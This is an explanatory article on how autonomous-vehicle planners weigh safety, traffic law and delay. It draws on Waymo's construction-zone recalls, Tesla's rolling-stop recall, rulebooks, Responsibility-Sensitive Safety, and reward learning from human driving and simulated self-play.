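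The Bay Area cars drove between cones that marked the next lane as closed. Waymo says the software may have been "inappropriately prioritizing" the need to avoid other hazards, may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company doesn't say what the other hazards were. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that in May his Waymo "started freaking out" where several lanes were merging and traffic was moving in from all sides. He said the car then sped up through a construction zone, with police chasing it. If the software was trying to avoid the merging vehicles, it might have rated the closed lane as the safest place to go.

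The phrase "and/or" is needed because sometimes the error can't be blamed on only one of the two failures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staying in the open lane has a cost of 20 because another vehicle is cutting in. The cost of entering the next lane is the probability that it is closed multiplied by the cost of driving in a closed lane.

| What happens | Probability that the lane is closed | Cost of driving in a closed lane | Expected cost of entering | Choice |
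|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software recognises the closure and weighs it properly | 0.9 | 500 | 450 | Stay |
| It misses the closure | 0.01 | 500 | 5 | Enter |
| It recognises the closure but gives it too little weight | 0.9 | 15 | 13.5 | Enter |
| It is unsure and gives the closure too little weight | 0.5 | 35 | 17.5 | Enter |

In the last row, correcting either number is enough to keep the car out. Raising the probability to 0.9 gives entering an expected cost of 31.5, and raising the cost to 500 instead gives it an expected cost of 250. An engineer could reasonably describe this as a failure of recognition, priority or both. The seven cars might also have failed in different ways.

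Engineers could investigate each event by replaying it in simulation and telling the planner that the lane is definitely closed. If the car still enters, the planner's priorities are wrong. If it stays out, better recognition would have prevented the error, though the planner might still give too little weight to a closure when the software assigns it a lower probability. Waymo doesn't report whether it ran such a test.

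### Taking old priorities onto a new road

Waymo links the school-bus fault to one software release, but not the freeway fault. The freeway recall covers software dating back to 17 March 2022. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in November 2025, according to CBS News. Priorities that had worked on city streets might therefore have failed on freeways without any recent change to the software.

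Suppose the penalty for a possible collision rises with the square of the car's speed, while the penalty for entering a closed lane stays fixed. At 65 mph, the collision penalty is more than ten times what it is at 20 mph. A closed-lane penalty that was large enough on city streets might be too small to keep the car out of a freeway construction zone when another vehicle cuts in.

Raising the closed-lane penalty could keep the car out of closed lanes, but it would also make the car more willing to risk a collision with a vehicle cutting in at freeway speed. An empty closed lane might sometimes be the best escape from that collision. The right penalty depends on whether the lane is empty or contains workers, machinery or an open trench, and a planner that uses one fixed penalty for every closed lane can't account for the difference.

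### The June fix and the return to freeways

After the Bay Area entries, Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May. It said it was working to "integrate recent technical learnings into our software", according to SFist (2026). Its safety board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The first public version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 17 June, described the remedy only as software improvements for detecting and avoiding construction zones, along with new operating procedures.

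According to the amended report of 2 July, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them higher priority over other freeway hazards, so it addresses both possible causes. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone.

Slowing down is useful because the car can do it before the software has confirmed a construction zone. If the car has entered a closed lane by mistake, a lower speed gives it more time to detect workers and shortens its stopping distance. Braking from 35 mph takes less than a third of the distance needed from 65 mph. But slowing down for a construction zone that isn't there can surprise the drivers behind, so the software still needs a threshold for how likely a zone must be before the car brakes.

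Outside the planner, Waymo also improved how it identifies planned construction zones and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that enters one. It began installing the software on 16 June, started to return to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. In September, it extended freeway service to Austin.

### Eleven more entries and California's ban

The fix didn't end the problem. Waymo's cars had eight incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' summary of a later recall filing. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

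On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It said they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into construction zones where people were working. The DMV cited an incident on US Route 101 near Burlingame in which three Waymo cars entered an active closure. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) dates the incident to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits the three incidents Waymo listed for 9 November.

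The DMV also cited a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles. The officers were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them to keep the road ahead clear. Potter reports that one officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down. AutoSpies adds that the car briefly used the shoulder.

This could have been either kind of failure. The software may have treated the patrol vehicles as slow traffic and overtaken them, without recognising that they were deliberately holding traffic back. Or it may have recognised them as police and given too much weight to making progress. The June fix had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. That improvement might not have applied if the software found no sign of construction around the traffic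 break.

Waymo also halted freeway service in every other market and filed recall 26E086 on 19 November. Like the recall over the hidden police officer, this one appears to cover the whole driverless fleet. According to AutoSpies, it includes vehicles with the sixth-generation system, which the June recall had left out. The Straits Times reports that Waymo attributed the closed-lane incidents to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo described the recall as one of its "standard steps".

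The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though the count rose from 11 in October and November to 13 in April and May, because by then Waymo had more cars and offered freeway rides in more cities. Waymo hasn't said how many construction zones its cars passed without trouble, so the rate is unknown. Even so, California's regulator wouldn't accept the remaining risk to road workers.

It is also unclear from public accounts of the new recall whether the software failed to recognise the closures or gave avoiding them too little priority. If it failed to recognise them, the higher priority it received in June would have made little difference. If it recognised them and the cars entered anyway, the new priorities were still too weak, or another part of the software overrode them. Waymo's statement that its cars could "enter and continue driving" in a closed lane suggests that some didn't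 detect the closure even after entering, although a car might also have kept going because it had no safe way back into traffic.

For the DMV to lift the freeway ban, Waymo has to show that its driverless cars can both detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them correctly. Until then, the cars can still carry passengers on the state's other roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

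## Tesla's rolling stops and the ranking of traffic rules

Tesla deliberately programmed some of its cars to pass stop signs without stopping, whereas Waymo didn't intend its cars to pass school buses or enter closed lanes. In October 2020, Tesla added a feature called "rolling stop" to Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, driver-assistance software that controls the car while a human supervises. With the feature on, a car could go through an all-way stop, an intersection where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla recalled the software in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA about the feature.

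### Seven conditions for not stopping

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions that had to hold before a car would roll through:

1. The driver had switched the feature on in the software's profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
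6. The car had sufficient visibility on its approach.
7. Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla doesn't mention a cost function, and the list of conditions works like a set of hard constraints. Rolling through the stop saved little time. A car that brakes from 5.6 mph to a standstill and speeds up again, both at 1.5 m/s², loses about 1.7 seconds, plus however long it pauses.

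The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The software worked as designed, but intended behaviour can still be a safety defect if it is too dangerous. NHTSA gave the risk of failing to stop at a stop sign as the reason for the recall. Rolling through a stop sign also breaks the law in most states, as Green Car Reports points out.

A full stop gives the sensors and the driver more time to notice someone they missed at first. If the software fails to detect a cyclist, the fifth condition appears to be met, and the car rolls through when stopping would have helped most. The fourth condition covers only moving cars, but drivers take turns at an all-way stop, so the car about to pull out is often stationary. Tesla's list doesn't include waiting cars, though the company may have dealt with them elsewhere in its software.

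Tesla could have added more conditions but chose to disable the feature, and it promised in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* that later releases would leave it out too.

### Red lights, opposing lanes and speed profiles

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas equipped with FSD, covering an estimated 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports involve cars that drove through red lights or into opposing lanes. In six of the crashes, a car ran a red light and collided with another vehicle.

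Some of the cars had apparently stopped at the light before setting off again. As with Waymo and the school buses, a car that stops has probably detected a reason to. But it could then have misread the signal or responded to a green light meant for another lane. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about the place caused the software to make errors. If the software gave red lights too little weight, the incidents would probably be more spread out. Tesla has since acted to address the problem at the Joppa intersection.

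In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent in December, NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence that could distinguish between these explanations. It requested a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must show how the software classified the signals and lane markings, whether this conflicted with its map, and what it planned to do. NHTSA also asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened, because FSD leaves the driver responsible for obeying the law. The agency had 62 complaints by then, and it gave Tesla until 19 January 2026 to reply.

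A year after the investigation opened, La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed the violations among Tesla's regulatory problems. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which a Model 3 ran a stop sign with driver assistance on. It isn't clear whether the driver was using FSD or Tesla's simpler Autopilot.

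Tesla lets drivers choose speed profiles for faster or more cautious driving. According to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, the company has promised that its cars in Europe won't exceed the speed limit by more than 10%, which would allow 55 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit. Such a cap deliberately lets saving time outweigh the law, but only up to a fixed point.

Tesla's robotaxis have no driver to take responsibility for the choice. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that they speed in active school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and four incidents, none of them a crash. La Opinión reports that NHTSA has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation.

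### Putting a price on a solid line

A designer can treat a traffic law as one more term in the cost function, or rank it above time so that no delay justifies breaking it. Suppose a truck has broken down in front of a car, the opposite lane is clear, and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line. Crossing the line adds 100 to the cost, and each second of delay adds 1.

| Expected wait | Cost of waiting | Cost of crossing | Weighted planner | Planner that ranks the line first |
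|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 30 | 100 | Waits | Waits |
| 150 seconds | 150 | 100 | Crosses | Waits |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 100 | Crosses | Waits |
| For ever | No limit | 100 | Crosses | Waits |

The weighted planner crosses once the delay passes 100 seconds, while the other planner never crosses. If the penalty is raised to 10,000, the weighted planner still crosses after a little under three hours.

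The two planners would behave identically at a stop sign. If running the sign also carries a penalty of 100, saving a few seconds never comes close to outweighing it. Ranking and weighing give different results only when the less important quantity can grow large or the penalty for breaking the law is small.

A speed profile could make that penalty smaller relative to delay without changing the penalty's own weight. If a hurried profile doubled the weight on delay, the car would cross the line after 50 seconds, and the penalty for breaking any other law in the sum would also count half as much relative to delay. If the law were ranked first, a profile could affect only the choice between lawful trajectories. Tesla hasn't disclosed how its profiles work, so this is a risk of the method and not a finding about its cars.

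The weighted planner also needs an estimate of how long the obstruction will last. If it looks only eight seconds ahead, no plan contains more than 8 units of delay, so it waits for ever as well. Designers can add the time already spent waiting, but that is a poor guide if the truck is about to move. PDM-Closed lacked such an estimate when it stopped behind two crashed cars.

### Comparing trajectories with a rulebook

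*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy ranked its rules. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority among them. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the car complies fully and rises as the violation gets worse.

Like a soft constraint, the score favors the smallest possible violation when a car has to break a rule. For a 45 km/h speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time spent above the limit by the largest excess speed. Ten seconds above the limit with a peak of 50 km/h then scores 50, and five seconds with a peak of 65 km/h scores 100.

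One rule can outrank another, two rules can share a rank, or the designers can leave the order between them open. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if this condition holds:

for every rule that x violates more than y does, y violates some higher-ranked rule more than x does.

When the designers have put all the rules in a single order, the planner picks the outcome with the lower score on the top rule. If the scores are equal, it moves down to the next rule.

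Censi and colleagues give an example with an obstacle in the lane and four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| C: cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| D: cross the line on a wider path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

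Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Keeping to the lane and leaving enough clearance come in between, with neither ranked above the other. B, C and D all beat A because A stays blocked, and C beats D because it is shorter. But under the rulebook neither B nor C beats the other, because each breaks a rule that the other obeys.

The designers have to decide which rule ranks higher before the car can drive. The planner chooses B if keeping to the lane comes first and C if clearance does. When nuTonomy tried both orders on its research platform, a Renault Zoe, the planner stayed in the lane under the first order and crossed the line under the second.

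A weighted sum can't leave such a choice open. It gives B and C a number each, so either one ranks higher or they tie, and a small change in path length would break the tie. Keeping the choice open is useful if a government wants to fix some priorities and leave the others to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues argue that national regulations should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate, because engineers shouldn't make those choices alone.

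A weighted sum also can't reproduce a strict ranking when violations can be any size. Suppose crossing the line adds 10,000 to the cost for each metre that the car intrudes into the other lane. A 1 cm intrusion then adds 100, and a delay of 101 seconds outweighs it. Whatever the weight, some intrusions will be small enough for a delay to outweigh them.

### Writing exceptions

The rulebook in the example would get the car past the broken-down truck, but it would cross the line immediately, even if the truck were about to move off. Ranking has no exchange rate, so "wait a reasonable time, then cross" has to go into the rules themselves. One way is to use this order:

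1. Avoid collisions.
2. Don't stay blocked for more than 60 seconds. (The score is the number of seconds beyond 60.)
3. Don't cross a solid line. (The score is the distance over the line.)
4. Avoid delay.

The car waits for the first minute because waiting breaks none of the top three rules. After that, waiting breaks the second rule, so the car goes over the line if it can do so without a collision, but only as far as it needs to.

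This exception would need its own exception, because a car in a long queue at a red light may also wait for more than a minute, and under the rule as written it would drive around the queue on the wrong side of the road. The second rule should apply only to an obstruction that isn't waiting for traffic, so the software has to distinguish such obstructions from queued cars.

Another option is to write the exception into the rule it modifies. Crossing a solid line could carry no penalty if a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the opposite lane is clear. Tesla's seven conditions were an exception of this kind to the rule about stopping. The method was reasonable, but the exception saved only a second or two, and the law didn't allow it. For stop signs and red lights, ranking the law above saving time seems the better default, with each exception written where a regulator can read it. However,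 somebody has to think of the exceptions in advance, whereas a weighted planner may find a way past an obstruction that nobody anticipated.

Strict ranking also causes trouble in ordinary driving. If the top rule scores collision probability, a trajectory with a probability of 0.0000010 beats one with 0.0000011, even if it takes ten minutes longer. Exact ties are rare on a continuous scale, so the planner would hardly ever use the lower rules. Thresholds help by creating ties. In nuTonomy's overtaking test, the clearance rule scored zero once the car was far enough from the obstacle, so the planner could choose using the other rules. But coming 1 cm too close still outweighs everything ranked below the clearance rule.

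Censi and colleagues tested a harsher case, in which two oncoming vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead of the car, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and couldn't stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, because no reduction in impact speed could make up for being at fault.

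In practice, rulebooks combine ranking with weighing. Designers can merge rules of the same rank into a weighted sum, as nuTonomy did with two rules about changing lanes near an intersection, and the weight nuTonomy chose affected the car's path. Even a single rule can involve weighing. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) scores a violation at each moment, then for each instance, then in total. For a rule about keeping clear of pedestrians, designers must decide whether passing three people slightly too closely is worse than passing one much too closely.

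Rulebooks are as vulnerable to omitted inputs as cost functions, and adding a rule later is awkward. A new rule is certain to preserve the existing order only if it goes at the very bottom, where it can do little more than break ties. Anywhere higher, it can change decisions that engineers have already tested.

nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, including rare ones such as "do not scare farm animals". *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) adds that developers have to document the hierarchy explicitly when they design the system.

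### A safe distance that time can't buy

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a hard constraint for collisions, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers work for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. They argue that nobody can guarantee a car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it, so they aim for a car that never causes one.

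"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a formal rule because testing alone would take too long. It puts the risk of a fatal accident at about one per million hours of human driving. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take around 30 billion miles of test driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

The best-known part of RSS is the minimum distance to a vehicle ahead. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula as:

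d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Here v_r is the speed of the car behind, v_f the speed of the vehicle ahead and ρ (rho) the response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car behind accelerates at its maximum rate, a, until it responds. It then brakes only at b_min, the minimum braking it is required to use, while the vehicle ahead brakes at b_max, the hardest braking it could reasonably use. The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind travels before it stops, and the last subtracts the distance the vehicle ahead travels.

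Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), with a = 2 m/s² and b_min = 4 m/s². These values are illustrative.

| Response time | Hardest braking by the vehicle ahead | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 25.4 m |

PDM-Closed's car-following formula would give a following distance of 31 m at this speed. But PDM-Closed uses its distance to calculate how hard to brake, whereas a planner with an RSS constraint would reject any trajectory that brought the car too close, however much time it saved.

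The parameters contain the assumptions about other drivers. If the car keeps 25.4 m away because it assumes that nobody brakes harder than 5 m/s², and the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the car could hit it at about 11 m/s without breaking the rule. Assuming the worst about every driver would avoid this, but the gaps would be long enough to disrupt traffic. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". People therefore settle the trade-off between safety and time when they choose the parameters, and the planner can't change it on the road. An industry project, IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, aims to derive suitable values from recordings of how Americans drive.

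Another driver can break the constraint by cutting in. An ordinary hard constraint might then leave the planner with no acceptable trajectory. RSS therefore pairs each safety condition with a "proper response", which in this case is to brake at b_min or harder after the response time. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) warns that these responses can be harsh and uncomfortable.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides a machine-checked proof that cars in one lane don't collide if they follow the rule, under assumptions that include the other vehicle staying within its limits. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes simulated collisions in which one road user's behaviour counted as proper at every step. Researchers are still extending the model, as in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded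 Autonomous Driving Services* (2026).

RSS also has rules for cutting in, right of way, poor visibility and evasive manoeuvres. Its right-of-way rule is that drivers should give right of way and not take it. The Google car arguably took it when it moved in front of the bus. But RSS is about avoiding blame for collisions, so it doesn't determine whether a car may cross a solid line on an empty road.

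### Ranked rules and human judgement

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi et al., 2021) tested whether a ranking of driving rules matches what people consider reasonable driving. Sixty-five experienced drivers watched pairs of simulated videos in which a car handled the same situation in two ways, and judged which was more reasonable. They made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs. Experts had written and ranked 14 rules without seeing the data.

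The experts' rulebook did not rank either option higher in 118 pairs, mostly because the choice was between being too close to a vehicle on the left and being too close to one on the right. On the other pairs, it matched the drivers' combined verdict 78.9% of the time. The median driver matched that verdict 84.1% of the time, so the rulebook predicted the group's opinion nearly as well as a typical member did.

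No ranking could have matched every driver's preferences, because in about a fifth of the pairs, at most 70% of the drivers preferred the same video. Helou and colleagues also trained models to combine the same 14 violation scores, and concluded that the rulebook was easier to interpret than the models without losing too much accuracy.

The experts ranked traffic laws individually. They put avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at the top and obeying the speed limit near the bottom, below keeping clear of parked cars. A car using their rulebook would break the speed limit to avoid passing a parked car too closely, but never just to save time, because none of the 14 rules is about delay.

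That omission limits what the experiment can show about Tesla's choices, since using the rulebook never required weighing the law against time. The simulated roads also had no stop signs or traffic lights, and Helou and colleagues note that people find it hard to judge speed from a simulation. The car broke an average of four rules per video, so the drivers were mostly choosing between flawed options. The results are therefore more informative about which rule to break when a car can't obey them all.

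## Scoring functions learned from drivers or from simulation

Designers can infer a planner's weights from recordings of people driving, or train the planner in simulation to maximize a reward. Both methods take much less tuning than choosing the weights by hand, but people still decide which facts the score can depend on.

In *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019), Sadat, Ren and colleagues at Uber complained that engineers spent much of their time retuning planners whenever other software changed. They built a planner that learns its weights from human driving. The researchers still wrote the terms by hand, so learning could change how much each term counted but couldn't add new ones. One term penalises the car for passing a stopping point short of any pedestrian who is likely to be in or near its lane. The penalty depends on how far past that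 point the car travels along the lane, not on its straight-line distance to the pedestrian, so the car can't avoid it by swerving around her.

### DriveIRL's proposals, filter and score

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) gave learning a larger role. Its planner, DriveIRL, comes from the self-driving company Motional and works in three stages.

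First, hand-written code proposes 50 to 150 trajectories, which range from braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 1.5 m/s². All of them return to the planned route.

Second, a hand-written safety filter rejects trajectories that would let the gap to the vehicle ahead fall below 1.5 m. The filter calculates the gap as if the car followed the trajectory for one second and then braked at 2.5 m/s², while the vehicle ahead braked at 3.5 m/s². A car that holds 10 m/s for that second, behind a vehicle at the same speed, therefore needs a gap of about 21 m. As with the RSS distance, the protection weakens if the vehicle ahead brakes harder than the designers assumed.

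Third, a neural network scores what is left, using six features:

- time to collision
- the car's speed, and the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead
- the highest jerk
- the highest sideways acceleration
- how well the trajectory continues the car's last second of movement
- how closely it keeps to the speed limit

The network turns each of the six features into a number between −1 and 1, taking the other features into account, and the score is a weighted sum of these numbers. A feature's contribution can therefore change with the situation, unlike in a simple sum. The network has about 88,700 adjustable values, far too many to set by hand.

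The researchers trained it on 182,032 recordings of skilled driving in Las Vegas, each 11 seconds long, or about 556 hours. They left out recordings with lane changes because they were mainly interested in how the car follows other traffic.

### Inferring a score from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. DriveIRL uses the maximum-entropy version, which assumes that drivers usually choose high-scoring trajectories but sometimes don't:

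P(chosen trajectory) = e^r(chosen) / (sum of e^r over all candidates)

Here r is a trajectory's score. Training adjusts the network to make the trajectories people chose as probable as possible.

In an invented example, a driver comes up behind a cyclist and can either slow down, which adds a four-second delay, or pass close by. Each second of delay subtracts 0.5 from the score, and the software has to learn how much passing close should subtract.

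| Penalty for passing close | Score for slowing | Score for passing close | Probability that the driver slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 27% |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| 4 | −2 | −4 | 88% |

If drivers in the recordings slow down 88% of the time, training produces a penalty of about 4, so nobody has to decide how many seconds a close pass should count for.

Now suppose that drivers slow for 95% of children on bicycles but only 30% of adults, and that one cyclist in ten is a child. The score has no feature for age, so the software scores both situations the same way. Overall, drivers slow 36.5% of the time, and training sets the penalty at about 1.4. Passing close then scores higher than slowing down. A planner that always picks the highest-scoring option passes close to every cyclist, including the children for whom drivers nearly always slowed. More recordings would make the 36.5%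 estimate more precise but would not change this behavior.

### Results with and without each feature

Phan-Minh and colleagues measured how much each feature matters by removing one at a time and testing the planner on 1,000 recorded scenarios.

| Feature removed | Safety score | Comfort score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.840 | 0.1% |
| Time to collision | 0.865 | 0.790 | 5.5% |
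| Vehicle ahead | 0.862 | 0.817 | 0.4% |
| Jerk | 0.863 | 0.825 | 0.1% |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.917 | 0.821 | 0.5% |
| Past movement | 0.901 | 0.697 | 0.5% |
| Speed limit | 0.881 | 0.809 | 0.2% |

The remaining features couldn't compensate for the loss of time to collision, even though one of them includes the distance to the vehicle ahead and the speeds of both vehicles.

Human driving alone wasn't a sufficient guide to safety. During training, the software's target was the candidate trajectory closest to what the human did, among those that passed a safety check. When the researchers dropped that check, the collision rate rose from 0.1% to 3.6%. Hand-written assumptions about safety therefore shaped both what the software learned from people and which trajectories it could choose on the road.

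In a separate test on 3,000 scenarios, DriveIRL with its filter had a collision rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.5% for the IDM car-following formula. It also stayed about twice as close to the human driver's trajectory, but IDM scored better on comfort. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the car, so collision rates in real traffic may differ.

Motional also tested DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip with a trained operator at the wheel. Without the filter, it drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the test rules required it. Those rules covered construction zones, bus stops and emergency vehicles, which are similar to the situations where Waymo's cars later went wrong. None of DriveIRL's six features identifies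 a bus stop, a closed lane or an ambulance.

### Choices that no weighting can explain

A learned score can sometimes reveal that it lacks a feature. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, add one number, β (beta), to the formula for people's choices:

P(choice) = e^(−β × cost of the choice) / (sum of e^(−β × cost) over all options)

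People nearly always choose the lowest-cost option when β is high, and choose at random when it is zero. The software estimates β along with the weights. If β is low even with the best weights, people's choices look irrational under every weighting the software can try, and the cost function may be missing something they care about.

Suppose drivers slow down on a clear street because a ball has just rolled across it. The software's cost function includes delay, discomfort and distance from obstacles, but nothing that represents the ball. Slowing takes more time, is slightly less comfortable and takes the car no further from any obstacle, so the function can never rate it as the better option if no weight is negative. If drivers slow nine times out of ten, the best fit is β = 0, which treats their choice as a coin toss. Coin tosses would split about evenly, so an engineer should look for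 a missing feature.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When 12 people guided the arm around the laptop, the method found the right weights with a high β. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, which the robot had no feature for, no set of weights stood out and β took its lowest possible value.

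Bobu and colleagues' method also reduced the harm from a missing feature. When someone pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, a standard learning method wrongly changed the weight on distance from the table, and the arm's path began to oscillate. Their method detected that it couldn't explain the push and barely changed the weight. A missing feature may also have distorted the weights in Sun and colleagues' lane-change data, where adding a courtesy term greatly changed the other weights.

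However, a low β doesn't show which feature is missing, and leaving one out doesn't always lower β. The child cyclists would probably go unnoticed, because slowing 36.5% of the time looks like a mild preference for passing with some inconsistency. Bobu and colleagues accept that their method can mistake a missing feature for noise, especially when the software has many features that could explain a choice. They suggest collecting more varied human input. Sorting the recordings by the cyclists' age would make the pattern obvious, but somebody would first have to suspect that age matters.

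### Self-play with varied weights

Software trained on recordings of human driving learns only from situations that people have driven through, and the recordings show few crashes. Li and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning could surpass human driving, because it optimises long-term results instead of copying what people did.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious example, GigaFlow, which was developed at Apple. Its simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One neural network controls all the road users, from lorries to pedestrians, and learns from all their experience. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days and costs under $8,000, based on the researchers' estimate of less than $5 per million km.

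The network is rewarded for reaching its destination and staying centred and aligned in its lane, and penalised for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk. None of these terms measures how hard other drivers have to brake.

During training, GigaFlow gives each simulated road user its own random weights. As a result, some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The network's input includes the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to learn to cope with them without that information.

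Somebody still has to choose the reward weights when the network drives. Lowering the weight on red lights makes the car more likely to run them when that helps it reach its other goals. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) notes that GigaFlow shifts the design effort from shaping the reward to choosing the range of weights used in training.

One version of the GigaFlow network did well on three benchmarks that define good driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a vehicle, whereas nuPlan's score leaves out red lights, penalises hard braking and rewards progress. In nuPlan, the network had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting, and two to other vehicles running red lights.

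GigaFlow drove more than 3 million km between incidents among copies of itself. For reference, the researchers note that US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. This doesn't show that GigaFlow is safer than people, because the researchers had set every simulated driver's weights to favour safety and reduced the random disturbances. They acknowledge that they tested it only in simulation and largely left out the problem of detecting objects.

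Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce GigaFlow's results with a public simulator. Their software didn't match GigaFlow's performance and often failed to stop for pedestrians, but they confirmed that changing the weights changed how the cars drove.

### A simpler reward

CaRL, also from 2025, keeps its weights fixed and uses a much simpler reward, based on how much of the route the car completes. Infractions milder than a collision multiply this reward by a factor below 1, much as a partial gate does in PDM-Closed.

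| | GigaFlow | CaRL |
|---|---|---|
| Other traffic in training | Copies of the same network | Traffic controlled by the simulator |
| Main reward | Reaching the destination | Share of the route completed |
| Weights | Random for each road user | Fixed |
| Penalties | Collisions, red lights, stop signs, harsh movement | Trip ends after a collision; milder infractions reduce the reward for progress |
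| Val14, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 90.6 |

CaRL's simple reward worked better than Roach's when training was scaled up. With Roach's reward, a sum of many terms, the car learned to stay still on many routes. A stationary car earns nothing under CaRL's reward, so the software has to make progress to improve its score.

GigaFlow uses more terms and scores higher, so large-scale training can work with a longer list. But the two systems differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* offers a closer comparison, between planners trained through self-play with two different rewards. One reward covered only goals, collisions and leaving the road, and the other added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. The planners did worse among vehicles driven by IDM than among copies of themselves, and the gap was larger with the longer reward.

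A short reward also has more omissions, since only the infractions that CaRL's designers listed cost the car anything directly.

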